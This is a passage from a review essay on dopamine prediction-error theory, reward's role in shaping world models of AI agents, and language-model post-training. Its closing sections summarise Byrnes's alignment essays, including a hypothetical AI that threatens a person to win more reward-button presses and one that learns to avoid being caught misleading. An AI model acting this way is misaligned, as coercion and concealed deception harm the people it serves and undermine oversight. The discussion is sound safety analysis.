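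Other tests from the NIDA group also count against the idea that the earlier cue acquires value. Rats will work to hear a cue that has value of its own. Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, found that rats worked for cues that had led directly to reward but not for a preconditioned one. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) reports that rats also did not work for a preconditioned cue whose link to another cue the team had strengthened by stimulating dopamine neurons. It also reports that, in preconditioning, rats respond well after 12 pairings of the neutral cues but less after 48. If dopamine added value, stimulating dopamine neurons during the pairings should increase the later response. If it strengthened the link between the cues, stimulation should make the response decline after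 fewer pairings, which is what the team concluded had happened.

The case for dopamine in factual learning is good but not overwhelming. In both original experiments, the comparison between the light-sensitive rats and the controls only just reached significance (p = 0.049 and p = 0.037). Sharpe's team also acknowledged that two seconds of stimulation lasts longer than a natural burst, and that neutral cues excite dopamine neurons less than unexpected rewards do. The light may also have made X more noticeable. The team argued against this because the rats learned no faster about X afterwards, but a boost lasting only a few seconds would be harder to rule out.

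### A different flavour of the same worth

A reward can also be surprising without being better or worse than expected. If a rat likes chocolate and vanilla milk equally, and gets vanilla when it expected chocolate, δ is 0. In 2017 Yuji Takahashi and colleagues reported that dopamine neurons fire at such a change anyway. NIDA's *Hot off the press January 2018* (2018) summarises the result as showing that value errors are a special case of a more general error signal. *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex* (Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found the effect again in healthy rats. Extra drops of reward and changes of flavour both made dopamine neurons briefly fire more, and damage to the hippocampus or orbitofrontal cortex disrupted these responses.

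A brief rise in firing could still mean only that something unexpected happened. To correct a factual mistake, the brain also needs to know what was unexpected. Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, used the pattern of firing across many dopamine neurons to work out which reward rats had wrongly predicted. A single number such as δ could not carry this information. In people, Suarez, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Sensory prediction errors in the human midbrain signal identity violations*, report that the midbrain's response to an unexpected kind of reward did not depend on how different that reward seemed from the expected one. Brain scans can't isolate dopamine neurons, though.

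Measurements of dopamine release suggest that dopamine does report only value. In *Dynamic mesolimbic dopamine signaling during action sequence learning and expectation violation*, Collins, Greenfield and colleagues (2016) measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens core of rats that had learned a sequence of actions. It responded to an unexpected change in the reward's value but not in its identity. According to the review *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond*, numerous studies fit the reward prediction error, including measurements of dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens. These results could be consistent with the pattern that Stalnaker and colleagues found if the neurons that respond to flavour send their axons elsewhere, or if the pattern averages out across the release from many neurons.

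### Stretching the reward prediction error

The reward prediction error account has a long record of successful predictions. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* describes many studies that found this error signal in monkeys' dopamine neurons. Supporters of the account can keep it by widening what counts as reward. If new information has a little value to an animal, a surprising light produces a small positive δ, which would explain the response to novelty that Kutlu and colleagues measured. This works less well for the change of flavour, since the rats already knew both flavours, and it doesn't explain how the firing pattern could identify the flavour.

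Another way to defend the theory is to assume that the learner makes better inferences. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* describes recordings in which dopamine neurons fired for a preconditioned cue that had never itself led to food. By then the rats could infer that food was coming, so this firing doesn't necessarily contradict the theory. Gershman (2017) accounts for such responses by adding Bayesian inference, in which the learner tracks how the values of different cues are correlated. If C has always come before X, finding out that X leads to food also raises the estimated value of C. The dopamine response is then an ordinary prediction error computed from these inferred values. This explains why the neurons fire for C once X has value, but it's less clear how it would explain the effect of silencing them earlier, when there was no value to infer.

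By 2024, Gershman, Assad and colleagues were describing the original theory as "probably too simple" in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*.

### Dopamine as a marker of causes

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) made a more radical proposal in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. On the standard account, an animal learns how often reward follows a cue. Jeong and colleagues argue that when something important happens, the animal instead searches its memory for what came before, and that dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth finding.

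The two directions can give very different answers. Divide a session into 100 short periods. A tone sounds in 10 of them, always with a pellet, and another 30 pellets arrive without a tone. Looking forwards, the tone predicts food every time. Looking backwards, it came before only 10 of 40 pellets. Bayes' rule converts one figure into the other:

P(pellet | tone) = P(tone | pellet) × P(pellet) / P(tone) = 0.25 × 0.40 / 0.10 = 1

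Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests on mice, measuring dopamine in the nucleus accumbens core. In one, inexperienced mice received drops of sugar water at random, 12 seconds apart on average. The dopamine response to the sugar rose over time in every mouse, even though they had licked eagerly from the first drop. If dopamine signals reward prediction error, the response should have started high and fallen slightly as the mice came to expect sugar in that place. In another test, the team lengthened the delay between a cue and its reward from 3 to 9 seconds. The mice adjusted their licking, but the dopamine response to the cue hardly changed, although a later reward should be worth less. In a third, two cues came before each reward, and the team suppressed dopamine from the second cue until the reward. All the mice learned, although the team's version of the standard model predicted that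 they would learn nothing.

These results are hard for the textbook model to explain, but its predictions depend on s, the states into which the animal divides its experience. Jeong and colleagues accept that they can't rule out every possible choice of states. They regard this flexibility as a fault, because a theory is hard to refute if its states can always be redefined.

In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) gave mice odour A on 40% of trials and followed it with water 75% of the time. Another 40% of trials were blank. The team then added water to 75% of the blank trials, without warning for some mice and after a new odour, C, for others. Half of all rewards now came after odour A in both groups, so a simple backward-looking count would be the same for both. The mice that got unannounced water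 licked less for odour A and had a much smaller dopamine response to it. In the mice that got announced water, licking stayed the same and the dopamine response fell only a little.

The reward prediction error can explain this if the animal also assigns a value to waiting between trials. The response to odour A is roughly the value after the odour minus the value of waiting. If, for simplicity, we count only the next trial, give water a value of 1, and halve that value when an odour must end before the water arrives, odour A is worth 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. In calculating the value of waiting, we halve everything once more for the wait itself.

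| Condition | Value of waiting | Response to odour A |
|---|---|---|
| No extra water | 0.5 × (0.4 × 0.375) = 0.075 | 0.300 |
| Unannounced extra water | 0.5 × (0.4 × 0.375 + 0.4 × 0.75) = 0.225 | 0.150 |
| Announced extra water | 0.5 × (0.4 × 0.375 + 0.4 × 0.375) = 0.150 | 0.225 |

Unannounced water raises the value of waiting, so odour A is a smaller improvement. Qian and colleagues chose the states in their model by hand, a freedom that Jeong's group objects to. But Qian's group also trained small neural networks on only the odours and rewards, using δ as the training signal. These networks developed similar states and matched the dopamine data.

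A commentary, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), took the results as reaffirming the standard theory, but supporters of the causal model still disagree. Garr, Cheng and Jeong (2024), in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, had already found that the causal model fitted data from rats better than a standard reinforcement learning model. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* argues that Qian's mice may have treated odours A and C as much the same. Every announced reward would then still have followed "an odour", which would protect the link between odour A and water. This is plausible because Qian's networks represented the two odours almost identically. A fairer test would announce the extra water with a sound or a flash of light, which the mice would be less likely to confuse with odour A.

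*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that the amount mice learned from each reward was proportional to the time between rewards. Mice would therefore learn as much in an hour from sixty rewards a minute apart as from six rewards ten minutes apart. With a fixed learning rate, the standard equation predicts much more learning from sixty. A learning rate that depends on the interval would account for the result, but the standard theory gives no reason to expect one.

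The argument over forward and backward learning matters less here than it may seem. On Jeong's proposal, stimulating dopamine neurons at the start of X made X an event whose causes were worth learning, so Sharpe's rats learned that C came before it. Dopamine would then teach facts without attaching value to them, but mainly facts about what causes the things that matter to the animal, such as food and punishment. This is another form of the claim that reward shapes representations.

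### Which findings depend on what dopamine means

The objection applies most strongly to experiments that used stimulation in place of reward. Those by Bao, Chan and Merzenich in rats, Bayazitov in mice, and Arsenault and Vanduffel in monkeys show that activity in or around dopamine neurons can change what the cortex represents, but not that value was responsible. The rats would press a bar for the current, so it was certainly rewarding, but their auditory cortex may have responded to it as a signal of surprise. Ordinary reward could still have the same effect, since unexpected rewards excite these neurons strongly. A neutral surprise might also have this effect, though probably to a lesser degree. The PET studies of attention have the same weakness, because a distractor that increases dopamine release might do so because it is unexpected.

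Other findings came from changing the reward itself, so they hold regardless of what dopamine signals. Henschke's mice developed more neurons selective for the striped pattern when the corridor had water. Schaffner's participants judged diagonal stripes more accurately when diagonal stripes paid more, and the touch neurons in Banerjee's study changed which texture they responded to when the rewarded texture changed. Krishnan's mice had less orderly place maps once they stopped expecting reward, before the researchers inhibited any dopamine neurons.

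Reward might work by being surprising or important, not by being good. The original experiment on value-driven attentional capture partly controls for this. One colour paid more on average, but payments for both colours differed from their colour's mean by an average of 1.28 cents. The payments were equally unpredictable, so uncertainty can't explain why the higher-paying colour would distract people more. Henschke and colleagues compared water with no water, which doesn't separate value from surprise in this way.

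The objection also implies that silencing dopamine to protect an animal's values would impair its other learning. Sharpe's second experiment suggests that a rat would become worse at learning which neutral event follows which. If dopamine taught only value, silencing it would stop the rat's desires from changing without affecting the rest of its learning.

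## Can an artificial agent learn a world model that reward does not shape?

Researchers can't easily take reward away from an animal without also changing how thirsty, alert or active it is. The designers of an artificial agent specify every training signal and which parts of the agent it can change, so they can stop reward from affecting the world model while the rest of the agent keeps running.

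Most of these agents are neural networks that learn from gradients. The gradient for a connection is the rate at which the network's error changes as that connection gets stronger, and training moves each connection in the direction that reduces the error. Take a tiny network with two connections in a row. The first has strength w and turns an input x into a representation z = wx. The second has strength u and turns the representation into a predicted reward, uz. If the actual reward is r, one training step changes them by:

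Δu = η(r − uz)z

Δw = η(r − uz)ux

With x = 1, w = 1, u = 0.5, r = 1 and a learning rate η of 0.1, the prediction is 0.5. This is too low by 0.5, so u rises by 0.05 and w by 0.025. Because w has changed, reward has altered the representation. An engineer can block the gradient to w, so that w stays at 1 while u still rises by 0.05. The network then learns to predict reward from a representation built by other signals, much like the simplest textbook learner.

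### Models that predict only what planning needs

DeepMind's 2019 program MuZero used a learned model to plan its moves in Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games. Its designers trained the model to predict reward, value and the choice of action, but not what the board or screen would look like. Every training signal that shaped its representations therefore came directly or indirectly from reward.

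Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, developed a theory of models like this. A planner uses its model to update its estimates of value. If v is the current estimate and π is a policy, or rule for choosing actions, the updated value of a state s is:

T(s) = average of [r + γv(s′)]

The average covers the actions π might choose and the next states s′ the model predicts. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in those sets.

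Suppose a rat leaves its chamber through a door that leads half the time to a room with a green light and half the time to a room with a red light. Each room has a value of 4. With γ = 0.9 and no reward on the way, the chamber's updated value is 0.9 × (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 4) = 3.6. A false model in which the door always leads to the green room also gives 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The two models are value equivalent here, so a planner does equally well with the false one.

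Then the red room runs out of food, and its value falls to 0. The true model now gives the chamber a value of 0.9 × (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0) = 1.8. The false model still gives 3.6, because it lacks a fact that made no difference until the values changed.

The more policies and value functions a model must serve, the less it can leave out. In an environment with ten states and four actions, a full model of where each action leads has 10 × 4 × 9 = 360 free numbers. Grimm and colleagues proved that m policies and k functions leave at most 10 × (40 − mk) of them undetermined, if none of the policies or functions is a combination of the others. With four policies, one for each action, five functions leave at most 200 numbers free and ten functions leave none. An agent that pursues many different goals may therefore need a much fuller model than an agent with one goal. Grimm and colleagues suggest that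 MuZero outperformed similar programs because its training covered many policies and functions.

The argument for leaving things out is that capacity is limited. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a later paper on the same principle, points out that a model learned without regard to its use may represent irrelevant parts of the environment. Grimm and colleagues compared models trained for value equivalence with models trained to predict the next state in three simple tasks, including a small maze and a game of catching a falling object. The models trained for value equivalence led to better choices, especially when the models were small. Specialising also helped the learner with few units in the fruit example, as long as the stakes stayed the same. In these experiments, too, each agent was tested in the environment its model had learned from.

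### Learning by reconstructing the input

Later agents took a different approach. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, which has three networks. A world model predicts the outcomes of actions, a critic estimates the value of each outcome, and an actor chooses actions. The world model compresses each image into a hidden state and must rebuild the image from that state. *MuDreamer* (2024) explains that this forces all the information in the image through the hidden state, whether or not it relates to reward.

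The world model learns by reducing a sum of errors:

total error = image error + reward error + continuation error + dynamics error + 0.1 × representation error

The continuation error measures how badly the model predicts whether the episode will go on. The dynamics error measures how badly it predicts its own next hidden state, and the representation error trains it to form hidden states that are easier to predict. In the example of the two rooms, the image error would penalize the false model for predicting a green light when the rat saw a red one. But the sum also includes the error in predicting reward, so reward helps shape DreamerV3's world model by design.

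To find out how much each signal mattered, Hafner's team retrained the agent on 14 varied tasks. In one version, they blocked the gradients from reward and value predictions, so that those predictions could no longer change the representations. In another, they blocked the gradients from reconstruction. The agent's performance depended mainly on reconstruction. An earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), reports that reward and value gradients improved performance further on some tasks.

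DreamerV3 outscored MuZero on Atari even though it relies on reconstruction. Its median score across 57 games was 830% of a human gamer's, compared with 693% for MuZero after the same number of frames. The two programs differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reconstruction.

Hauri and Zenke (2026), in *Dreamer-CDP*, give more exact figures for the effect of removing each signal. They used Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, and a score that gives extra weight to achievements an agent rarely reaches. Their agent, Dreamer-CDP, turns each image into a list of numbers and learns to predict the next list instead of reconstructing images. Training increases the cosine similarity between the predicted list and the real one. A network could achieve a high similarity without learning anything useful by giving every image the same list. To prevent that, Hauri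 and Zenke blocked the gradient that would have adjusted the real list to match the prediction, and made the predicting part learn faster than the rest.

| Agent | Main signals that train the representation | Crafter score |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Reconstruction and reward | 14.5% |
| DreamerV3 without reconstruction | Reward | 3.2% |
| MuDreamer | Reward, value and the action just taken | 7.3% |
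| Dreamer-CDP | Predicting the next list, and reward | 16.2% |
| Dreamer-CDP with reward gradients blocked | Predicting the next list | 12.7% |

(All five also learned to predict their own hidden states and the end of the episode.)

Without reconstruction or a substitute for it, the agent learned very little, even though it still had reward. Blocking the gradients from the reward predictor lowered Dreamer-CDP's score by only about a fifth. The drop is probably real, because if both averages come from seven runs, as in the main comparison, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 200 comparisons. So reward made the representation more useful, but the agent could achieve most of its score with a world model built almost entirely without reward.

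These scores measure how well an agent plays, not what its world model represents. The comparison also depends on which measure is used, since Dreamer-CDP matched DreamerV3 on the Crafter score but collected less total reward (9.8 compared with 11.7). Predicting the end of an episode isn't entirely neutral with respect to reward, because an episode may end when the player dies.

Reconstruction has a drawback too, since it uses capacity on details that don't matter for behaviour. According to Hauri and Zenke, MuDreamer did better than Dreamer on tasks with naturalistic backgrounds. A moving background changes many pixels but doesn't affect reward, so predicting values and actions may have helped MuDreamer ignore it. MuDreamer did poorly in Crafter, where actions provide a weaker signal.

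### Reward still steers the data

Even when reward's gradients are blocked, reward can still influence a world model through the agent's actions. DreamerV3's actor learns to maximise reward, and its actions produce the images from which the world model learns. In Minecraft, the agent earns a point the first time it obtains each of twelve items, from a log to a diamond. As it improves, it will spend more time underground, where the diamonds are. Its world model will then train on many images of tunnels and few of deserts, and will probably predict tunnels better. A once-rewarded colour that attracts a person's glances would influence that person in the same indirect way.

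An engineer could have an agent collect its data by acting at random, as Grimm and colleagues did in their experiments. This works in a small maze. In Minecraft, an agent acting at random would hardly ever reach a mine, so its world model would be free of reward's influence but would contain almost nothing about mines.

A world model can also be trained on fixed recordings. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap) describes Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from offline (previously collected) data. Dreamer 4 practised inside its world model, so its own pursuit of reward did not affect the recordings. But the recordings still reflect the goals of whoever made them. If the players were looking for diamonds, the world model will again encode a lot about tunnels.

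### Same maze, same reward, different representations

Two agents can also learn different representations from the same reward. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two agents in a simulation of a labyrinth other researchers had built for mice. Reaching the goal took six left-or-right decisions and earned a reward of 1. The agents saw the maze from above, and their networks were identical except for the final output layers.

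One agent used DQN (deep Q-network), which learns how much future reward each action will bring and picks the best one. The other used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which directly adjusts the probability of each action. PPO also estimates future reward, but only to make its learning less noisy.

The team wanted to know which states each network would treat as alike. In a room of four squares with the reward in the top-right corner, for example, the top-left and bottom-right squares are mirror images, each one step from the reward. If we swap the two squares, and swap "up" with "right", the task stays the same. A learner that merges them has three states to learn about instead of four, which is called state abstraction. But the best action is "right" from the top-left square and "up" from the bottom-right one, so a learner that groups states by their best action would keep them separate.

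Halvagal and colleagues recorded each network's activity for every position in the maze and calculated the cosine similarity between the activity patterns for each pair of positions. Both agents had solved the maze after training. DQN's activity was similar for positions that were equivalent in the structure of the task and much less similar for positions that merely shared a best action, while PPO showed the reverse.

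The two groupings overlap, which could have made the result harder to interpret. Of all pairs, 2.4% were structurally equivalent and 30% shared a best action. Among the structurally equivalent pairs, 62% also shared a best action, so DQN would inevitably show some similarity between positions with the same best action. But only 5% of the pairs with a shared best action were structurally equivalent, so the overlap can't explain PPO's result.

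DQN also replays old experience, whereas PPO learns from what it has just done. To separate the effect of this difference from that of the training objective, the team added an agent that used Deep SARSA, which estimates value like DQN but learns from fresh experience like PPO. In a smaller maze with four decisions, its representations resembled DQN's, which suggests that the objective matters more than the source of the data.

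The control is imperfect because the SARSA agent also received a bonus for getting closer to the goal. Structurally equivalent positions are equally far from the goal, so the bonus may have helped make their representations similar.

DQN may also have learned something simpler than task structure. Halvagal and colleagues acknowledge that structurally equivalent positions in this maze have the same value, so a network that grouped positions purely by value would produce the same result. They looked for the same pattern in two other tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and playing the video game Pong. In both, only DQN represented mirror-image situations as more alike than random pairs, but the effect was weaker than in the maze, particularly in Pong.

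### Does the grouping help with a new game?

A representation that captures the structure of one task might help an agent learn another. Halvagal and colleagues tested this on Breakout, Space Invaders and Pong, three Atari games with some mirror symmetry. They trained each agent on one game for 10 million steps, replaced its output layer and trained it on a second game. For comparison, they trained other agents on the second game from scratch.

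| Second game | First game | DQN: from the start → after first game | PPO: from the start → after first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Pong | 4.15 → 4.90 | 5.13 → 4.73 |
| Breakout | Space Invaders | 4.15 → 5.45 | 5.13 → 5.06 |
| Pong | Breakout | 11.78 → 12.69 | 2.12 → −1.67 |
| Pong | Space Invaders | 11.78 → 5.89 | 2.12 → −2.05 |
| Space Invaders | Breakout | 19.27 → 19.29 | 15.72 → 15.17 |
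| Space Invaders | Pong | 19.27 → 20.17 | 15.72 → 16.82 |

Earlier training helped DQN in five of the six cases and PPO in one. However, each average comes from only three runs, and all but one of DQN's gains were smaller than the standard deviation of its scores without earlier training. QRDQN, a related value-based method, gained less than DQN and did worse at Space Invaders after learning Pong.

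In DQN's one failure, its score in Pong halved if it had learned Space Invaders first. Halvagal and colleagues note that the direction of the symmetry changes between these games. This can't be the whole explanation, because it also changes between Breakout and Pong, where DQN improved slightly whichever game it learned first. The researchers describe the link between representation and transfer as a correlation. A better test, which they suggest, would be to train PPO to group states by task structure and see whether it then transferred better.

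The maze result is more convincing than the transfer result, and it complicates the claim that reward shapes representations. If two identical networks can receive the same reward and still represent a maze differently, then we can't predict what an animal or machine will represent from its rewards alone, because the learning rule also matters.

### Can one representation serve every reward?

Some researchers train agents without any reward, hoping to produce a representation that will work for whatever reward comes later. The idea depends on splitting value into a part about the world and a part about reward:

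Q(s, a) = Σ M(f | s, a) × r(f)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s. Each f is a possible future situation, r(f) is its reward, and M is the share of its future the agent will spend there, with near moments counting more than distant ones. Suppose a rat that turns left will spend 60% of its future in the green room, 30% in the red room and 10% in the corridor. If food in the green room provides a reward of 1 and the other places provide nothing, turning left is worth 0.6. If the food moves to the red room, turning left is worth 0.3, and the rat can work this out without learning anything new about the building.

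However, M depends on how the rat behaves. Once the food is in the red room, the rat will tend to go there more often, which changes the shares. A method called forward-backward representation learning is designed to handle this by learning M for many kinds of behaviour at once. It gives each future situation a short code and summarises any new reward as an average of these codes, weighted by how rewarding each situation is. The method then uses this summary to select a way of behaving that suits the reward.

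In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved that this can work exactly only if the code contains at least as many numbers as there are combinations of state and action. Ten states and four actions would require a code of at least 40 numbers. If states or actions vary continuously, as they do for a robot, no finite code is long enough.

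A small example shows what goes wrong with a shorter code. Ignore actions, and suppose that the three places in the rat's building are equally common in the training data and have codes of two numbers each: (1, 0) for the green room, (0, 1) for the red room and (1, 1) for the corridor. A reward of 1 in each room and −1 in the corridor has the summary:

[(1, 0) + (0, 1) − (1, 1)] / 3 = (0, 0)

The summary for no reward is also (0, 0), so the learner can't tell the two apart. Making the rewards and penalties a thousand times larger multiplies the true values by a thousand but leaves the summary unchanged. Zheng and colleagues proved that with any code that is too short, some rewards can make the error in value as large as you like.

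Strictly, the answer to their question is no, except in small worlds, but an imperfect code can still be useful in practice. Zheng and colleagues proposed a simpler method that learns M only for the behaviour that produced the training data, then improves on that behaviour once for each new reward. Its training is more stable, though it doesn't aim for the best possible behaviour. In ten simulated control tasks, it performed 24% better on average than the original method when given a new reward without further training.

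This result shows that a limited learner must leave something out, because it can't prepare for every possible reward, but it doesn't show that reward has to determine what is left out. Reward does determine this in MuZero. In DreamerV3, it depends mostly on how difficult images are to reconstruct, and in Zheng's method, it depends on the training data and the length of the code. A learner that leaves things out without regard to reward may lack knowledge it needs when it gets its goals, but its knowledge won't be biased towards one goal in advance. Zhong's unrewarded mice were in a similar position when they learned to distinguish two pieces of the same photograph.

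### What later training changes in language models

Large language models acquire most of their factual knowledge by learning to predict text, without reward. Developers then post-train them, first on examples of good answers and then often with signals about which answers people prefer or which solutions are correct. Researchers can therefore use post-training to test whether reward-like signals reorganise knowledge a network already has.

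Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, before and after post-training. To find where the models stored simple facts, they recorded a model's internal activity on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France". They then gave it the false statement "The city of Seattle is in France" and replaced the activity at one word in one layer with the activity recorded from the true statement. If the model then leaned towards calling the false statement true, that location had carried some of the relevant knowledge.

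Repeating this for every layer and word produced a map of where the facts were. Llama's maps from before and after post-training correlated at about 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements, which covered cities, the sizes of numbers, Spanish translations and other facts.

The correlations probably make the maps look more alike than they are. Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, and most locations matter little, so the two maps agree at many locations only because both are zero there. At individual locations, the maps differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the important locations were largely the same.

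The team also moved activity between the two models. Activity from the original model nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. Post-training apparently kept the old representations usable and added new ones.

Du and colleagues found a similar contrast between truth and refusal. In each model, they calculated a direction that stands for truth by taking the average difference in activity between true and false statements. Post-training barely changed this direction. It considerably changed a second direction, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones and controls whether the model refuses, and the original model's version of that direction had little effect in the post-trained model. Du and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues, who found that a model trained to avoid toxic language kept the components that promote it and learned many small adjustments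 that bypassed them.

These results suggest that post-training changes how a model uses its knowledge more than the knowledge itself. But the study doesn't show how much of the change, or lack of it, is due to reward. Some of the post-trained models had only learned to imitate good answers, while others had gone through every stage of post-training. Storage locations had changed little in either group, but different organisations had trained the two Llama versions on different data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the reward stage. The models are also much smaller than the leading models of 2026, and the facts tested were simple and learned before post-training began.

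Representations in a post-trained model also depend on the prompt. Halvagal and colleagues described a small maze to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger post-trained model, in six different formats. In every format, the model's activity was similar for positions with the same best action, as in PPO. Its activity was also similar for structurally equivalent positions, beyond what their depth in the maze would explain, but only when the prompt included a tree diagram of the maze. The model's weights were the same each time, so this difference came from the prompt and not from training. Halvagal and colleagues did not test the model before post-training, so it isn't clear whether reward contributed to its grouping of positions by action.

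## Can values be held fixed while knowledge keeps changing?

The designers of an artificial agent can stop reward from changing its world model, and they can also stop reward from changing its values. In the rat's learning rule, V(s) becomes V(s) + αδ after each surprise, so setting the learning rate α to zero would leave every learned value unchanged. The world model could still use sensory input to correct its predictions.

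Byrnes discusses this idea at length in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. The case for it is that any reward function, the rule or circuit that sets how much reward each outcome brings, has flaws. Suppose an AI gets reward whenever a person presses a button marked "good". Early on it gets presses by being helpful, and it comes to value helpfulness. Further updates fit its values more and more closely to the reward, which depends on the button. A capable AI might then find that threatening the person produces more presses. Researchers call this specification gaming, scoring well on a measure in a way that its designers didn't want. Byrnes calls the continued updating over-sculpting, and the obvious remedy is to stop updating the AI's values before this goes too far.

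Byrnes rules out freezing an AI's knowledge, because an AI that can't keep learning how the world works won't get anything important done. Freezing its values may also make it less capable, though Byrnes expects the loss to be manageable. An AI that valued only human flourishing could in principle work out, each time, that recharging its battery serves that end. According to the *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*, a real agent would probably need to value recharging directly, as a shortcut. So the values of useful means have to keep changing while the value of the end stays fixed, and nothing in the agent's code distinguishes the two.

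Byrnes suggests letting new desires form but limiting their strength. A limit on each desire may not be enough if a plan's value is the sum of the values of its parts. If flourishing is fixed at 10 and every other desire is capped at 3, a plan that serves four lesser desires can score 12 and beat a plan that serves only flourishing.

### The costs of stopping

Freezing all of an agent's values at a chosen moment works only if they are right by then. Byrnes doubts that designers could count on this. An AI might learn either "don't be misleading" or "don't get caught being misleading". Both require it to model what the other person believes, so the honest version isn't obviously simpler. People get annoyed when they catch a deception and don't react when they miss one, so Byrnes expects the AI to learn the dishonest version first, and freezing its values early would preserve that version.

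A more selective method would allow some updates and block others, and Byrnes thinks the human brain may already do this for compassion. He hypothesizes that inborn circuits detect faces, voices and touch, and that a learned model of other people updates only while those circuits are active. When nobody is there, the model keeps working but its learning rate is zero. This would explain why most people don't gradually learn to betray absent friends, even when they would benefit and nobody would find out. Byrnes admits that this account is oversimplified, and the essay includes no experiment that isolates the mechanism.

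Byrnes regards path dependence as a minor drawback of stopping the updates. The values an agent ends up with depend on what it happened to experience before then, so they are harder to foresee than the behaviour of an agent that maximises a reward function, which people can read in advance.

The main problem with holding values fixed is that concepts change, as when the rat discovers that it has two kinds of pellet. Byrnes gives the example of talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith, which fits some associations of "helpful" and clashes with others. A person in this case would keep thinking about it and draw on the social instincts that supply human reward. An AI without those instincts might settle on a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace the muddled concept with new ones that start with no value, and so become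 indifferent.

Byrnes thinks people tend to underestimate this problem. "Flourishing" is partly a synonym for "good", so someone deciding whether a strange future counts as flourishing will check whether it seems good to them. The concept appears to extend well to new cases because the person is using their whole moral sense to apply it.

One reader of the essay objected that language models such as Claude already reason in detail about unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions learned from human writing and later training. On this view, much of morality is cultural knowledge that a world model can learn. That would make the problem easier, since an agent with frozen values could draw on its growing knowledge of what people would say about a new case. But the agent would still have to value acting on that knowledge, and "what people would say" could also come to mean more than one thing, because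 people might give one answer at first and another after an AI had argued with them.

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Byrnes argues that it is hard to draw a principled line between informing someone and manipulating them, because people's goals are changeable and not fully settled. A perfectly precise concept would avoid this problem, but Byrnes knows of none that would stay precise in any future an AI could create and would also be both safe for the AI to pursue single-mindedly and useful against rogue AIs. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), a review of the year's work, Byrnes concludes that planting values directly and designing a better reward function both have severe problems, "which might or might not be solvable at all".

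### Values choose the evidence

Even values that never change affect what an agent learns, because they influence what evidence it seeks. *Valence & Beliefs* (Byrnes, 2023) describes this effect in people, using "valence" to mean the brain's judgement of how good or bad a thought is. Wanting something to be true doesn't usually make people believe it. Someone who hopes for a full wallet and opens an empty one sees that it's empty, because the world model learns from the mismatch between prediction and sight. But someone who wants to believe that socialists are violent can search for news of violent socialists, read the top 50 stories and avoid thinking about how they chose them. If one socialist in 1,000 were violent, a learner that read 50 stories about violent socialists and 50 about others, and simply counted cases, would put the rate at 50%.

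Values can bias thinking in the same way, because the value of a thought is roughly the sum of the values of its parts. Someone looking for a way to open a coconut keeps the pleasant idea of the open coconut in mind, which makes the search appealing. Someone looking for flaws in their own design has to keep "and then it fails" in mind. If that idea is worth −4 and each possible flaw is mildly interesting at +1, each thought has a total value of −3, and they will probably give up early. For a colleague who wants the design to fail, the idea might be worth +4, which would bring the same thoughts to +5. Byrnes says this is why organisations set up separate "red teams" to attack their plans.

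The psychological evidence on wishful belief is mixed. *Forming beliefs* (Sharot and Garrett, 2016) reviews evidence that people learn differently from good and bad news, which positively biases their beliefs about themselves. But *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) found no positive bias on matters like cancer survival and infant mortality, where nearly everyone would prefer the same answer. The estimate was precise enough to rule out an effect a third as large as those for politics and for people's own performance.

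Byrnes's account could explain the difference. In that account, people often avoid a thought because being wrong would embarrass them or lose them their friends' respect, and few people have that much at stake in a figure for infant mortality. It remains unclear how much of the bias comes from choosing evidence and how much from weighing it. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reviews open questions, including selective exposure to information and selective recall.

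Byrnes also thinks values help form concepts. The world model predicts the brain's own sense of good and bad along with sights and sounds, so the brain uses that sense when it groups things together. For example, a person who likes religion but dislikes Scientology is likely to say Scientology isn't really a religion. As possible evidence, Byrnes discusses a 2000 study by Finucane and colleagues, in which people tended to rate technologies as either safe and beneficial or risky and useless. Byrnes accepts the finding but suspects that some people misread "beneficial" as "good overall".

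Byrnes expects capable AI to have similar biases. An AI that can choose what to think about and which data to seek can choose badly, but Byrnes doubts that an AI without this freedom could do innovative science. A smart AI would probably learn habits that correct most of the bias, as people do when being wrong hurts them. For example, few people deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella. But an agent has little incentive to correct a mistake that doesn't affect anything it currently values.

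### Separate networks and planned exploration

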